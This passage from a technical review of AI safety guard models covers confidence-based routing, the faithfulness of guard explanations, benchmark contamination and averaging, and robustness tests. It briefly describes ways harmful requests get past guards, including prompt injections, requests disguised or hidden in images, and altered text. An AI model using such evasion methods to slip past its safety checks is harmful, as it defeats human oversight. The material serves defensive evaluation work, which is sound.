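Na suggests running a label-only guard on everything and sending uncertain items to a reasoning guard or a person. If the fast guard takes c₁ seconds, the slow one takes c₂, and a share p of items goes on to the slow one, the average time is

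c₁ + p × c₂

With Na's timings, if 15% of items are sent on to the slower model, the average wait is 0.068 + 0.15 × 10.1, or about 1.6 seconds. Most users wait less than a tenth of a second, but the rest wait about ten seconds. SingGuard's hybrid mode applies the same idea within one model.

The fast guard has to be less confident on the items it is likely to get wrong. ResponseGuard's error rate was 17.2% on all items but 5.5% on the half it was most sure of. The other half must therefore have had an error rate of about 29% and contained 84% of all its mistakes. In a related field, *CT0* (2026) describes a model for sorting security alerts and similar cases. Sending on the 15% of cases with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 raised accuracy on the rest from 94.8% to 99.6%.

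Sending doubtful items to a second stage helps only if that stage judges them more accurately than the first. A reasoning guard would need an error rate below 29% on the items ResponseGuard sets aside to improve the overall result, and Na did not test whether one achieves this. On one of *CT0*'s tasks, combining its two modes was eight points worse than using the better mode alone.

The uncertainty band also has to be set carefully. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a classifier for toxic text whose best threshold was 0.15. A margin of 0.15 on either side sent on every item scoring from 0 to 0.30, which was most of the traffic, while a margin of 0.05 would have sent on only the borderline cases. A band that suits one kind of input may not suit another. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that a guard trained without a special calibration loss kept a high F1 on the items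 it decided itself, but was confident enough to decide far fewer items on new kinds of input.

A system can also use the policy, rather than confidence, to choose which cases to send on for reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues recommend skipping reasoning when the policy is the same as in training and turning it on when the policy is new or altered. The extra time would then go to the cases where reasoning helped their Llama guard most.

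Neither rule catches the fast guard's confident mistakes under a familiar policy. If it confidently labels "I want to fly" with the rooftop photo as harmless, the reasoning guard never receives the message. An operator can estimate how often this happens by also sending a random sample of the confident verdicts to the reasoning guard and having people check them.

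## Whether the explanations are true

Before relying on a guard's explanation of its verdict, a human reviewer needs to know whether the explanation describes the input correctly, whether it applies the policy correctly, and whether the verdict follows from it. An explanation can fail any one of these checks and pass the others, as in these invented examples for the rooftop photo and "I want to fly".

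| Explanation | Verdict | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person on the roof is holding pills and may harm themselves | Unsafe | The photo shows no pills |
| The person on the roof is threatening other people | Unsafe | The risk is self-harm, not violence |
| The person on the roof may be about to jump | Safe | The verdict contradicts the explanation |

Accuracy and F1 would count both unsafe verdicts as correct and ignore the mistakes in the explanations.

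### Checking each stated fact

*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for false descriptions and misapplied policies in explanations of memes. It used four public datasets that label each item as harmful or harmless and give harmful items a more specific label.

| Dataset | Memes | Subject | Finer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | 3,544 | COVID-19 | Type of target |
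| Harm-P | 3,552 | US politics | Type of target |
| MAMI | 11,000 | Misogyny | Type of misogyny |
| PrideMM | 5,063 | LGBTQ+ Pride movement | Stance |

The simplest method, direct prompting, has a model describe the meme, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. Three others add steps. U-CoT+ first converts the meme into structured text, MIND has two model agents debate it, and ALARM learns warning signs from clear-cut memes. Five more (Visual CoT, DyFo, ZoomEye, DeepEyes and Thyme) let the model crop the image or zoom in. All five base models come from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the comparison doesn't include OmniGuard or the GuardReasoner models.

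To check a description, a language model removes opinions from the explanation and splits the rest into single facts. A vision model then compares each fact with the image:

visual evidence score = facts the image supports / facts stated

Suppose a photo shows a woman in a red coat, alone at the edge of a roof. The guard model generates this explanation: "A woman in a red coat stands at the edge of a roof while two men pull her back. She may be about to jump." The photo supports the claims that there is a woman, that her coat is red, that there is a roof, and that she is at its edge. It doesn't support the claims that there are two men and that they are pulling her back. Four of the six claims are supported, so the score is 67%. "She may be about to jump" is an interpretation, so it isn't scored. The verdict "unsafe" is still right despite the two errors.

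The score measures how well the image supports an explanation, which isn't quite the same as whether the explanation is true. Wang, Zhao and colleagues count "played by Chris Barrie" as an error in an explanation of a still from the comedy *Red Dwarf*. Barrie did play the character, but the image has no actor credit. The score also ignores omissions, so an explanation that said only "a woman stands on a roof" would get 100% if the image showed one.

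### More accurate verdicts with less accurate descriptions

With direct prompting, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 73% to 81% for visual evidence across the four datasets. The 32-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower on all four. In the newer Qwen3 family, the larger model scored two to four points higher than the smaller one, but at least 14% of the facts it stated were still unsupported.

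The table shows results on Harm-C with the larger Qwen2.5-VL. The last column is a separate score for applying the policy, explained below.

| Method | Accuracy | Visual evidence | Safety attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 60.5% | 69.1% | 87.5% |
| U-CoT+ | 72.6% | 59.1% | 87.3% |
| MIND | 68.6% | 55.6% | 82.9% |
| ALARM | 66.4% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Visual CoT | 63.8% | 70.4% | 86.1% |
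| DyFo | 63.3% | 67.2% | 87.4% |
| ZoomEye | 61.3% | 56.8% | 83.8% |
| DeepEyes | 75.4% | 66.0% | 80.3% |

Every elaborate method gave more accurate verdicts than direct prompting, but five of the seven gave less accurate descriptions. DeepEyes gained 14.9 points of accuracy, while its visual evidence score fell from 69.1% to 66.0%. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the paper's appendix names the smaller Qwen2.5-VL as DeepEyes's base model. Compared with that model under direct prompting, DeepEyes's accuracy was 9.0 points higher and its visual evidence score was 7.3 points lower.

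The most accurate model doesn't always give the best explanations. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) had eight models identify and explain figurative meaning in memes, and two people rated the explanations for 90 of them. The explanations from the model with the best average detection score were rated higher than those from a smaller version of the same model only for avoiding invented content, and about the same or slightly lower on the other criteria. All eight models correctly labelled one meme as a metaphor but overlooked the point of the joke, which was that the water spilled before it reached a glass.

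### The right verdict for the wrong reason

An explanation can describe a meme correctly and still misjudge why it is harmful or harmless. Wang, Zhao and colleagues measure three such errors. Over-flagging means inventing harm in a harmless meme, under-flagging means explaining away harm, and mis-attribution means flagging a harmful meme but naming the wrong target, type or stance. The safety attribution score is

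1 − (over-flagging rate + under-flagging rate + mis-attribution rate) / 3

They calculate it only on explanations without visual errors, so the one about the two men on the roof wouldn't count.

With direct prompting on PrideMM, Qwen3-VL-8B had error rates of 10.3%, 13.0% and 45.1%, for an average score of 77.2%. The average obscures the 45.1% rate for mis-attribution, where the model named the wrong stance. Some of these answers may still be reasonable readings, since Zhou and colleagues' raters approved of some explanations whose labels differed from the official ones.

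Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that guard models wrongly report harm more often than they miss it, but their instructions to the judge model bias the comparison toward this result. The judge counts under-flagging only if an explanation mentions clearly harmful content and then calls it harmless, so a guard whose explanation never mentions a slur isn't penalized.

Larger models did better at attribution. With direct prompting, the larger Qwen2.5-VL scored 7 to 14 points above the smaller one, and the larger Qwen3 beat its smaller version on every dataset.

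### Why zooming in helps little

Models made more mistakes about colours, counts and relations than about whether something was in the picture. Whether an image is harmful often depends on relations, such as who is holding a gun or whom an insult targets. One model described the film villain Thanos, raising a gloved fist, as a video-game hero holding a gun.

Zooming in should help with such details, but models with access to the tools often didn't use them. With DyFo, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL used a tool on 21% to 28% of memes, and Qwen3.5-27B on only 2% to 13%. Many crops also kept most of the picture. Wang, Zhao and colleagues set a generous limit, counting a crop as focused if it covered less than 85% of the image. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL still produced a focused crop on only 12% to 15% of memes.

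But using the tools more often isn't enough. Qwen3-VL-32B used them on 51% to 66% of memes, yet its visual evidence score was lower with DyFo than with direct prompting on all four datasets. A model can also zoom in on the right object and misidentify it. In a meme that presented bleach as medicine for the virus, Thyme zoomed in on the bleach bottle, called it cough drops, and labelled the meme harmless.

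### Rewarding zooms that improve the description

Wang, Zhao and colleagues address this with tool-contrastive training, which is meant to reward zooming only when it makes the description more accurate. Before training, the original model explains each meme without tools, and the researchers record the explanation's visual evidence score as a reference. They then train the guard with GRPO, having it write eight outputs per meme with access to the tools. An output earns a bonus if its score exceeds the reference by more than a small margin, and a penalty if it falls short by more than that margin.

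With a reference of 75% and a margin of five points, an output scoring 90% would get the bonus, one scoring 60% would get the penalty, and one scoring 78% would get neither. The full reward also depends on whether the verdict is correct, whether the output follows the required format, and the visual evidence score itself. The table shows average results across the four datasets, all with the smaller Qwen2.5-VL.

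| Method | Accuracy | Visual evidence | Safety attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 63.7% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Standard GRPO | 70.4% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| Thyme | 74.2% | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| New training, no contrastive reward | 72.3% | 86.7% | 79.9% |
| Full tool-contrastive training | 74.4% | 96.3% | 81.0% |

Standard GRPO improved verdicts without improving descriptions. Tool-contrastive training raised the visual evidence score by about 20 points while matching Thyme's accuracy.

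The 96.3% probably overstates the improvement, because the reward and the test use the same scoring procedure. A guard can raise its score by leaving out details it might get wrong. For the bleach meme, the newly trained guard gave the correct verdict, but its explanation refers to the bleach only as "a product", omitting the detail a reviewer most needs. The published formula also gives the bonus to any output that beats the reference, whether or not zooming caused the improvement. To rule out these shortcuts, researchers would need to count the important facts the guard omits and compare its explanations with and without the tools.

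### Verdicts that contradict the guard's own reasoning

A guard can reason correctly and still give the wrong verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a study of text guards, calls this under-enforcement when the reasoning identifies harm but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement when the reasoning supports allowing the item but the verdict is "unsafe".

A judge model gives each explanation two scores from 1 to 10, one for how well it applies the policy and one for how well the verdict follows:

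consistency = λ × policy score + (1 − λ) × verdict score

where λ sets the balance. If the explanation that someone may be about to jump got 9 for policy but 2 for its "safe" verdict, its consistency would be 5.5 with λ at 0.5.

The guard model ConsisGuard was first fine-tuned on explanations that DeepSeek-R1 wrote to fit known labels, excluding those with low consistency. Its developers then identified the attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between tokens) most involved in the reasoning and those most involved in the verdict, and summarised each group's activity as a vector. Further training penalised the guard when these vectors, or the difference between them, departed from the values measured on consistent examples.

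| Version, 7 billion parameters | Prompt F1 | Response F1 | Prompt consistency | Response consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.94% | 68.05% | 8.02 | 8.42 |
| Without the distilled explanations | 75.90% | 77.85% | 9.13 | 9.30 |
| Without the attention-head stage | 81.10% | 80.78% | 9.11 | 9.09 |
| Full ConsisGuard | 81.58% | 81.65% | 9.39 | 9.41 |
| DPO instead of the attention-head stage | 80.69% | 80.88% | 9.65 | 9.71 |

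ConsisGuard's F1 is less than a point above that of the eight-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which scored 80.82% on prompts and 81.22% on responses. The DPO version was more consistent but less accurate, which is possible because a verdict can follow faithfully from bad reasoning. Small differences in consistency mean little here, because a second table in the paper lists the same base model at 8.39 on prompts instead of 8.02. That gap is larger than the 0.28 points that the attention-head stage added.

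The text guard ARBITER, from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, generates one argument that a prompt is harmless and another that it is harmful, then compares them before giving its verdict. Two people checked 200 examples and found that the comparison agreed with the verdict in about 85% and reached the correct conclusion in about 80%. Some of the comparisons that disagreed with the verdict may be unfinished, since each was limited to 40 tokens.

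### When a model judges the explanation

Checking explanations by hand is slow, so both projects mostly used models as judges. In the meme study, Qwen models judged the output of other Qwen models, and related models may miss the same errors. Wang, Zhao and colleagues do not report that people checked the judges' verdicts. In one error they published as an example, the caption was too blurred for them to read, so they relied on the judge's verdict that the guard had misquoted it.

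An unreliable judge could change the headline figures considerably. If it rejected 20% of true facts and accepted 5% of false ones, a guard would score only 73% when 91% of its statements were true. Comparisons between methods are more reliable, provided the judge makes similar mistakes on all of them. Having people label a few hundred facts would give a rough estimate of the judge's error rates.

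A well-written argument can also influence the judge. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human and 13,600 model ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. Adding arguments for or against an answer shifted both groups' ratings, and the models were more sensitive to the arguments. This matters more for ConsisGuard's judge, which reads the whole argument, than for a judge that checks one visual fact at a time. Wang, Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may inherit the judge's bias and call for broader human validation.

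### What an audit record can establish

The guard's explanation, which Wang, Chu and colleagues describe as an audit trail, records what the guard wrote but not necessarily what caused the verdict. In Na's tests, new reasoning traces seldom changed verdicts on text. A trace reconstructed after the verdict is even weaker evidence of what caused it. Islam and colleagues report a semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89 between their guard's reconstructed traces and its teacher's reasoning. This shows that the guard can imitate the teacher's explanations, but not that it used that reasoning to reach its verdicts.

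Exact quotations are easier to check. ARBITER lists the words that make a prompt unsafe, so researchers can delete them and run the guard again. When they trained and tested it on Aegis 2.0, deleting all the listed words lowered the average probability of "unsafe" from 0.99 to 0.19. When they trained and tested it on WildGuardMix, the probability fell only to 0.56, so other parts of the prompt still mattered. Deleting the words can also remove the harmful request, which should lower any good guard's score. The test therefore supports the choice of words, but not the guard's written reasoning about them. When the risk comes from text and a photo together, as with "I want to fly", the explanation would also have to identify the relevant part of the photo.

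Software can also build an explanation from logged decisions. The moderation system in *MoMoE* (2025) records the votes and confidence of several models, and GPT-4o summarises the log for moderators. The researchers checked 120 summaries by hand, and all matched the log. Moderators can rely on such a summary to see that the models disagreed, but not why each voted as it did.

### What reviewers and users can rely on

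Explanations can make it harder for people to notice a model's mistakes. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people reported illegal social media posts and chose the law each post broke. One group got a single AI suggestion with a reason, another got AI arguments for and against applying several laws, and a third had no AI help.

| Correct choices | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
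|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

Based on these figures, the single suggestion gives better results overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Decisions took longer with the arguments, at a median of 236 seconds against 204. The participants were reporting posts, not reviewing a guard's verdicts, but a reviewer who gets one confident explanation faces a similar risk.

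Explanations can help when readers can check the argument themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, with AI help. When the AI was wrong, people answered 47.5% of questions correctly with a model-written explanation, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the AI's answer. A moderator who has the post and the policy can check a guard's explanation in a similar way, but one who has only the guard's description of a photo can't tell whether the pills it mentions were there.

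A user appealing a block knows what they posted, so they can easily spot an invented detail in the guard's explanation. The block may still be right for another reason, so the reviewer has to compare the post with the policy, preferably before reading the explanation.

The guard's full reasoning may not be suitable for the user either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page says the model's raw reasoning is for developers and safety practitioners, not general users. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists "hallucinated chains of thought" among the safety challenges. A short notice that names the rule and the part of the post that broke it would give the user something specific to contest.

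## How robustness is measured across benchmarks

A guard is robust if its verdicts stay accurate when its inputs differ from its training data. They can differ in several ways:

- a new dataset, which other people collected and labelled
- a new harm category, which the training data did not cover
- reworded or degraded inputs, such as mistyped text, compressed images or noisy recordings
- another language
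- deliberate evasion, where someone designs an input to get past the guard

A guard can handle one of these and fail on another. Good evasion scores are the weakest evidence of robustness, because a benchmark contains a fixed set of old attacks, while a real attacker can keep changing an input until it gets through.

### What the test suites contain

Most papers measure robustness by averaging scores over many public test sets. The table shows the number of sets in three such suites. The counts for images, video and audio include sets that also contain text.

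| Suite | Text | Images | Video | Audio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, prompts | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 24 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, responses | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| SingGuard | 21 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

SingGuard's 35 benchmarks include several datasets twice, once for requests and once for answers. The next table describes some of the main datasets, with the number of prompts in each and the F1 score of the seven-billion-parameter guard in *GuardReasoner-Omni*.

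| Test set | Contents | Prompts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Real conversations with a chatbot | 5,083 | 76.6% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Harmful requests only | 100 | 99.0% |
| XSTest | Safe requests with alarming words, and harmful ones | 446 | 87.5% |
| UnsafeBench | Real and AI-generated images | 2,037 | 81.7% |
| SPA-VL | Questions about images | 7,000 | 99.6% |
| Fake Video Corpus | Debunked and verified videos | 279 | 69.1% |
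| MuTox | Recorded speech | 1,148 | 45.4% |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | Harmful spoken requests only | 1,000 | 99.95% |

At least six of the 24 prompt sets contain only harmful items: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, SorryBench, AdvBench, Jailbreak-AudioBench and the part of OR-Bench in this suite. The scores themselves reveal this. Without safe items, there are no false alarms, so precision is always 100% and

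F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

On 100 harmful prompts, a guard that catches 98 gets an F1 of 98.99%, and one that catches 99 gets 99.50%. Every score reported for SimpleSafetyTests fits this formula with a whole number of caught prompts, as do the scores for the other five benchmarks. The formula also makes weak guards look better than they are, since a recall of 80% becomes an F1 of 88.9%.

Labels in the Fake Video Corpus depend on whether a video's claim is true, which a guard often can't tell from the video. GuardReasoner-Omni's accuracy there was only 57.4%, despite a respectable F1 of 69.1%.

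### How the choice of average changes the ranking

The seven-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-Omni has an average F1 of 86.0% on audio prompts. The five scores behind that figure are 100%, 99.95%, 98.5%, 80.3% and 45.4%. Their plain mean is 84.8%. The paper instead weights each score by the number of items in the set:

average = (n₁ × F₁ + n₂ × F₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

The two averages for audio are close, and an operator could not tell from either one that the result on MuTox is 45.4%. MuTox is the only one of the five sets that the paper describes as a study of toxic speech in many languages. Two of the other sets contain only harmful requests.

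The weights matter more for images. SPA-VL makes up 48% of the image items, and GuardReasoner-Omni scores 99.6% on it. Removing the weights lowers its image average from 92.4% to 84.1% and its lead over the seven-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL from 16.3 points to 8.9. SPA-VL also carries two thirds of the weight in the response average, which rises from 72.9% to 79.6% when the weights are removed.

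On text prompts, the choice of average changes which guard comes first. The plain means below are calculated from the paper's nine text scores.

| Guard | Weighted F1 | Plain mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose reading | 84.3% | 89.3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | 83.8% | 89.7% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 82.0% | 89.2% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 79.8% | 89.6% |

PolyGuard ranks tenth when datasets are weighted by their number of items and second when they are weighted equally. It does poorly on ToxicChat, which supplies 41% of the text items. The equal weighting counts ToxicChat no more than SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 prompts that nearly every guard catches. Neither average is correct in general, because the first depends on how many items each team happened to collect and the second on how many datasets of each kind happened to be published. An operator should weight the datasets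 by how closely they resemble its own traffic.

A guard's rank also depends on the choice of test sets. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared 35 guards on 19 groups of tests, seven of which had no safe items. They ranked the guards by the geometric mean, the 19th root of the product of the 19 scores, which drops sharply if one score is very low. Their own small guard for Russian and English came third, but it fell to fifth when they removed three groups they had built themselves.

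### When training and test data overlap

A test set can overlap with training data by sharing the same items, or by containing different items from the same dataset family, with the same collectors, style and labelling rules. Most developers try to avoid the first kind of overlap and accept the second. Whenever a public dataset supplies both training and test items, *SingGuard* keeps the official test split out of training, but the guard can still learn the dataset's style and labelling rules.

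Ten of OmniGuard's 15 test sets come from dataset families that Zhu and colleagues also used to train it. Of the other five, the three that combine text with another modality contain no safe items. Only OpenAI Moderation and SafeWatch-Bench can therefore be used to measure how often OmniGuard wrongly flags safe items from a family it wasn't trained on.

Of the 24 prompt sets used to test GuardReasoner-Omni, 12 come from families in its training data and 12 from other families. If shared families inflated the scores, the guard should score higher on the first 12. The table gives the seven-billion-parameter guard's unweighted mean F1 for each group.

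| Sets included | Families also in training | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 80.7% (12 sets) | 90.3% (12 sets) |
| Without the six harmful-only sets | 78.9% (11 sets) | 84.4% (7 sets) |
| Also without VA-SafetyBench | 78.9% (11 sets) | 80.2% (5 sets) |

The held-out families score almost ten points higher, mostly because they include five of the six harmful-only sets. The gap nearly disappears in the last row, which also drops two VA-SafetyBench sets that may have no safe items either. Training on a family may still have an effect, because the two groups still differ in difficulty and that could hide it. One held-out set, the audio set Nemotron, may also be a spoken version of a family in the training data, because it has 1,928 prompts and 813 responses, exactly as many as the text set Aegis 2.0.

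Comparing two guards on the same benchmark controls for its difficulty. GuardReasoner-Omni leads GuardReasoner-VL by 22 points on SPA-VL, which is in its training data, and by 18 points on HoliSafe, which is not. It leads by six points on UnsafeBench and one on LlavaGuard's set, and trails by almost three on VLGuard, although its training data includes all three families. Overlap with the training data therefore can't be the main reason for its gains on images. A conclusive test would be to retrain the same guard without one family, much as Zhu and colleagues did with whole modalities.

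A guard can also learn the patterns of one type of benchmark. In *SingGuard*'s tests, the image-and-text guard LLaVAShield scores over 99% on three sets of jailbreak-style attacks but 59.2% on SPA-VL and 64.1% on BeaverTails-V. *SingGuard* attributes the near-perfect scores to training on jailbreak templates and notes that a single average can hide this effect.

Training data can contain direct copies of test items. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish text classifier, searched its training data for items from six public test sets. It found 899 of PL-Guard's 900 items, because that set's test data had been added to the training data as just another source. It excluded PL-Guard and reported results on four of the six sets. The set used for its main results had no matches.

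Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts and 3.2% of the ToxicChat items overlapped with their training data, so their guard's F1 of 82% on the Aegis prompts may be too high. They searched only for matches within one language, so they would have missed an English test item that appeared in the training data in Russian.

### Why one guard gets several scores

Llama Guard 3's F1 on ToxicChat is 30% in Oblakov and colleagues' tests, 37.7% in Zhu and colleagues' and 48.7% in *GuardReasoner-Omni*. The last two scores differ even though both papers list the same number of test items. Comparing two guards across two papers can help find the cause of such differences.

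| F1 | Llama Guard 3, in *SingGuard* | Llama Guard 3, in *GuardReasoner-Omni* | WildGuard, in *SingGuard* | WildGuard, in *GuardReasoner-Omni* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation prompts | 79.0% | 79.0% | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| WildGuardMix prompts | 76.7% | 76.8% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| HarmBench prompts | 85.4% | 98.9% | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| SorryBench prompts | 59.4% | 88.2% | 59.0% | 96.0% |
| WildGuardMix responses | 70.3% | 70.3% | 51.9% | 75.6% |

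The first two rows match almost exactly, so both teams probably used the same items and ran the guards in much the same way. On HarmBench and SorryBench, both guards score far lower in *SingGuard*, which suggests that the two teams used different items or labels under the same benchmark name. In the last row, Llama Guard 3's scores match but WildGuard's differ by almost 24 points, so the items are probably the same and the difference lies in how each team ran WildGuard or read its output.

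The form of the input can also differ between papers. *GuardReasoner-Omni* treats VLGuard as a set of images alone, while *SingGuard* lists it among sets that combine images with text. Llama Guard 4 scores 40.7% on VLGuard in the first paper and 65.1% in the second. Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled every image safe in Zhu and colleagues' tests on three image sets, but *SingGuard* reports an F1 of 43.2% for it on one of those sets, UnsafeBench. The complete failure in Zhu and colleagues' tests therefore seems to depend partly on how the researchers presented the images.

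Prompt wording alone can move a score by 20 points. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested five text guards with seven prompt templates each. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. Some guards also write answers that the testing software can't interpret. *SingGuard* counts these as errors, while Oblakov and colleagues leave them out.

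The same guard can get different scores from different testing programs, even when one team runs both. Oblakov and colleagues tested their guard on 945 Russian responses and got an F1 of 75.6% with one program and 67.1% with another. The second program counted 15 more false alarms and one more missed harmful response. Only about 61 of the responses were harmful, so these extra errors were enough to lower precision from 68.9% to 56.8%.

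Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect guard can reach, and the limit is lower when harm is rare. If 100 of 1,000 items are harmful and 2% of the labels in each class are wrong, a perfect guard will seem to miss 18 harmful items and raise two false alarms, for an F1 of 90.7%. A guard that correctly applies its own rules will also seem to make mistakes wherever the benchmark's rules differ. To combine datasets, researchers have to map many kinds of labels onto "safe" and "unsafe", and each mapping, such as counting "abnormal" surveillance clips as "unsafe", can add more mismatches.

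### New prompts

Young tested ten text guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones to check whether good benchmark scores carry over to new prompts. Every guard with reported results for both groups did worse on the new prompts, with Qwen3Guard's accuracy falling from 91.0% to 33.8%.

Those figures reflect the mix of safe and harmful prompts as well as how well each guard catches harm. About 38% of the public prompts are safe, but only ten of the new ones are, so a guard that passes almost everything will lose accuracy on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. The last two columns below estimate that share from Young's figures, assuming that each guard passed the ten new safe prompts at its usual rate.

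| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harm caught, public | Harm caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different mix of examples, since it already missed most of the harmful content in the public set. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, however, caught a much smaller share of the harmful content than they had in the public set.

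Young suggests that the guards may have trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts, unlike the public ones, also present harmful requests as ordinary professional ones, a style Young expected to get past the guards. With 145 prompts, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about eight points. That is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result, but it makes the guards' ranking on the new prompts uncertain.

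*CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a stricter design to test a different tool, a second model that estimates whether a guard's verdict is correct. The researchers leave out one dataset at a time, build the second model from the others, and test it on the omitted one. Each dataset counts equally in the average. Second models that received labelled examples in their prompts improved accuracy by 10 to 26 points, with smaller gains for the stronger guards. Fine-tuned models were less reliable, and one based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama lowered accuracy on these unfamiliar datasets for two of the three guards.

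### Damaged inputs and other languages

Tests of reworded or degraded inputs often measure only how many harmful inputs a guard misses, but changing the input can also cause false alarms. Oblakov and colleagues systematically altered both harmful and harmless Russian requests. Their guard wrongly flagged 1.6% of the unaltered harmless requests and 26.2% of those typed with the wrong keyboard layout.

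F1 can be misleading in such a comparison, so readers also need both error rates. Llama Guard 4's F1 rose from 49% on the original requests to 78% on the altered ones. The share of harmful requests it missed fell from 38% to 16%, but its false-positive rate rose from 7% to 24%. Much of the rise in F1 comes from the larger share of harmful requests in the altered set, 43% compared with about 7% in the original, judging by the reported scores.

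*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial image moderation services. The researchers took sexual images that a service had flagged and counted how many it passed after a simple change. Converting the images to greyscale changed 1.1% to 4.2% of the verdicts, depending on the service, while another simple change affected 6.3% to 44.0%. Using each service's own first verdict as the baseline keeps mislabelled test images from distorting the results. But the test leaves out harmless images, so it can't detect a service that starts to flag everything.

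Studies of related classifiers suggest that this could happen. In *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025), noise made one model label more images as private, which raised its recall on private images and lowered it on public ones. Unclear answers, which the researchers had to convert into a verdict, rose from 7.1% of images to as much as 33.5%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) tested video classifiers with wind noise added to the sound or blur added to the picture, and one method fell from second place to seventh. Neither study tested safety guards, and comparable tests of video and audio guards are scarce.

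The easiest way to isolate the effect of language is to test models on translations of the same items. Oblakov and colleagues used 4,417 prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a system's instructions, in English and Russian. Llama Guard 3 caught 71% in English and 60% in Russian, while the largest Qwen3Guard caught 83% in English and 90% in Russian. The set has no safe items, so it is unclear whether Qwen3Guard is better at recognising the attacks in Russian or just flags more Russian text.

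Averages over multilingual sets mix the effect of language with other differences between the sets. *SingGuard* reports an F1 of 84.1% on PolyGuardPrompts and 52.0% on RTP-LX for the loose reading of Qwen3Guard. Both sets cover many languages, so the gap must come from their content, labels or choice of languages, not from moving from English to other languages.

### Counting refusals that the guard did not make

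A chat system with a guard can refuse a request either because the guard blocks it or because the guard passes it and the model behind it declines. Studies of whole systems often credit the guard with both kinds of refusal.

In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated them. When a guard blocks a request, the software returns a fixed message and never calls the model, so the researchers could count the guard's blocks by searching for that exact message. A judge model then counted refusals among the remaining answers. The guard's share is

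share = guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + model's refusals)

They placed WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two models that also read images, and sent 100 harmful requests in each setting.

| What WildGuard received | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
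| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last setting can occur only in an experiment, where the benchmark stores the plain version of a disguised request and the software may pass it to the guard. In a deployed system, an attacker doesn't supply the plain version. Zhang and colleagues found that several published testing programs make it easy to pass the plain version to the guard by mistake, because they keep only one version of each request.

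In another comparison, a system with a multimodal guard refused all 100 harmful requests, and the guard made 99 of those refusals. A system with a text-only guard refused 91, but the guard made none of them. Repeating the test with harmless requests showed that the two text-only guards passed every image request, harmful or not, because the software never gave them the image. If the test had used only harmful requests, their low recall would have looked like they were poor at classifying harmful content.

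Measuring how much harm a guard prevents requires comparing the share with that from a run without the guard, because the model might have refused the same requests anyway. One model answered 60% of the harmful image requests without a guard. The multimodal guard reduced this to 2%, while the text-only guards left it at 59% and 61%. Another model answered only 6% without a guard, so even a perfect guard could lower the figure by only six points.

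### A protocol for comparing guards

A fair comparison starts with test families that none of the guards trained on. Testers should publish the training sources next to the test sets and search for copied items, including translations and spoken versions. If a guard's training data is secret, newly written items are the only safe choice. They need the same mix of safe and harmful items as the older set they are compared with.

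A benchmark's safe items should include difficult ones. Oblakov and colleagues pair harmful Russian prompts with harmless ones on a related topic, such as drugs with pharmacology, or fascism with the history of fascism. Everyday traffic should go in a separate group.

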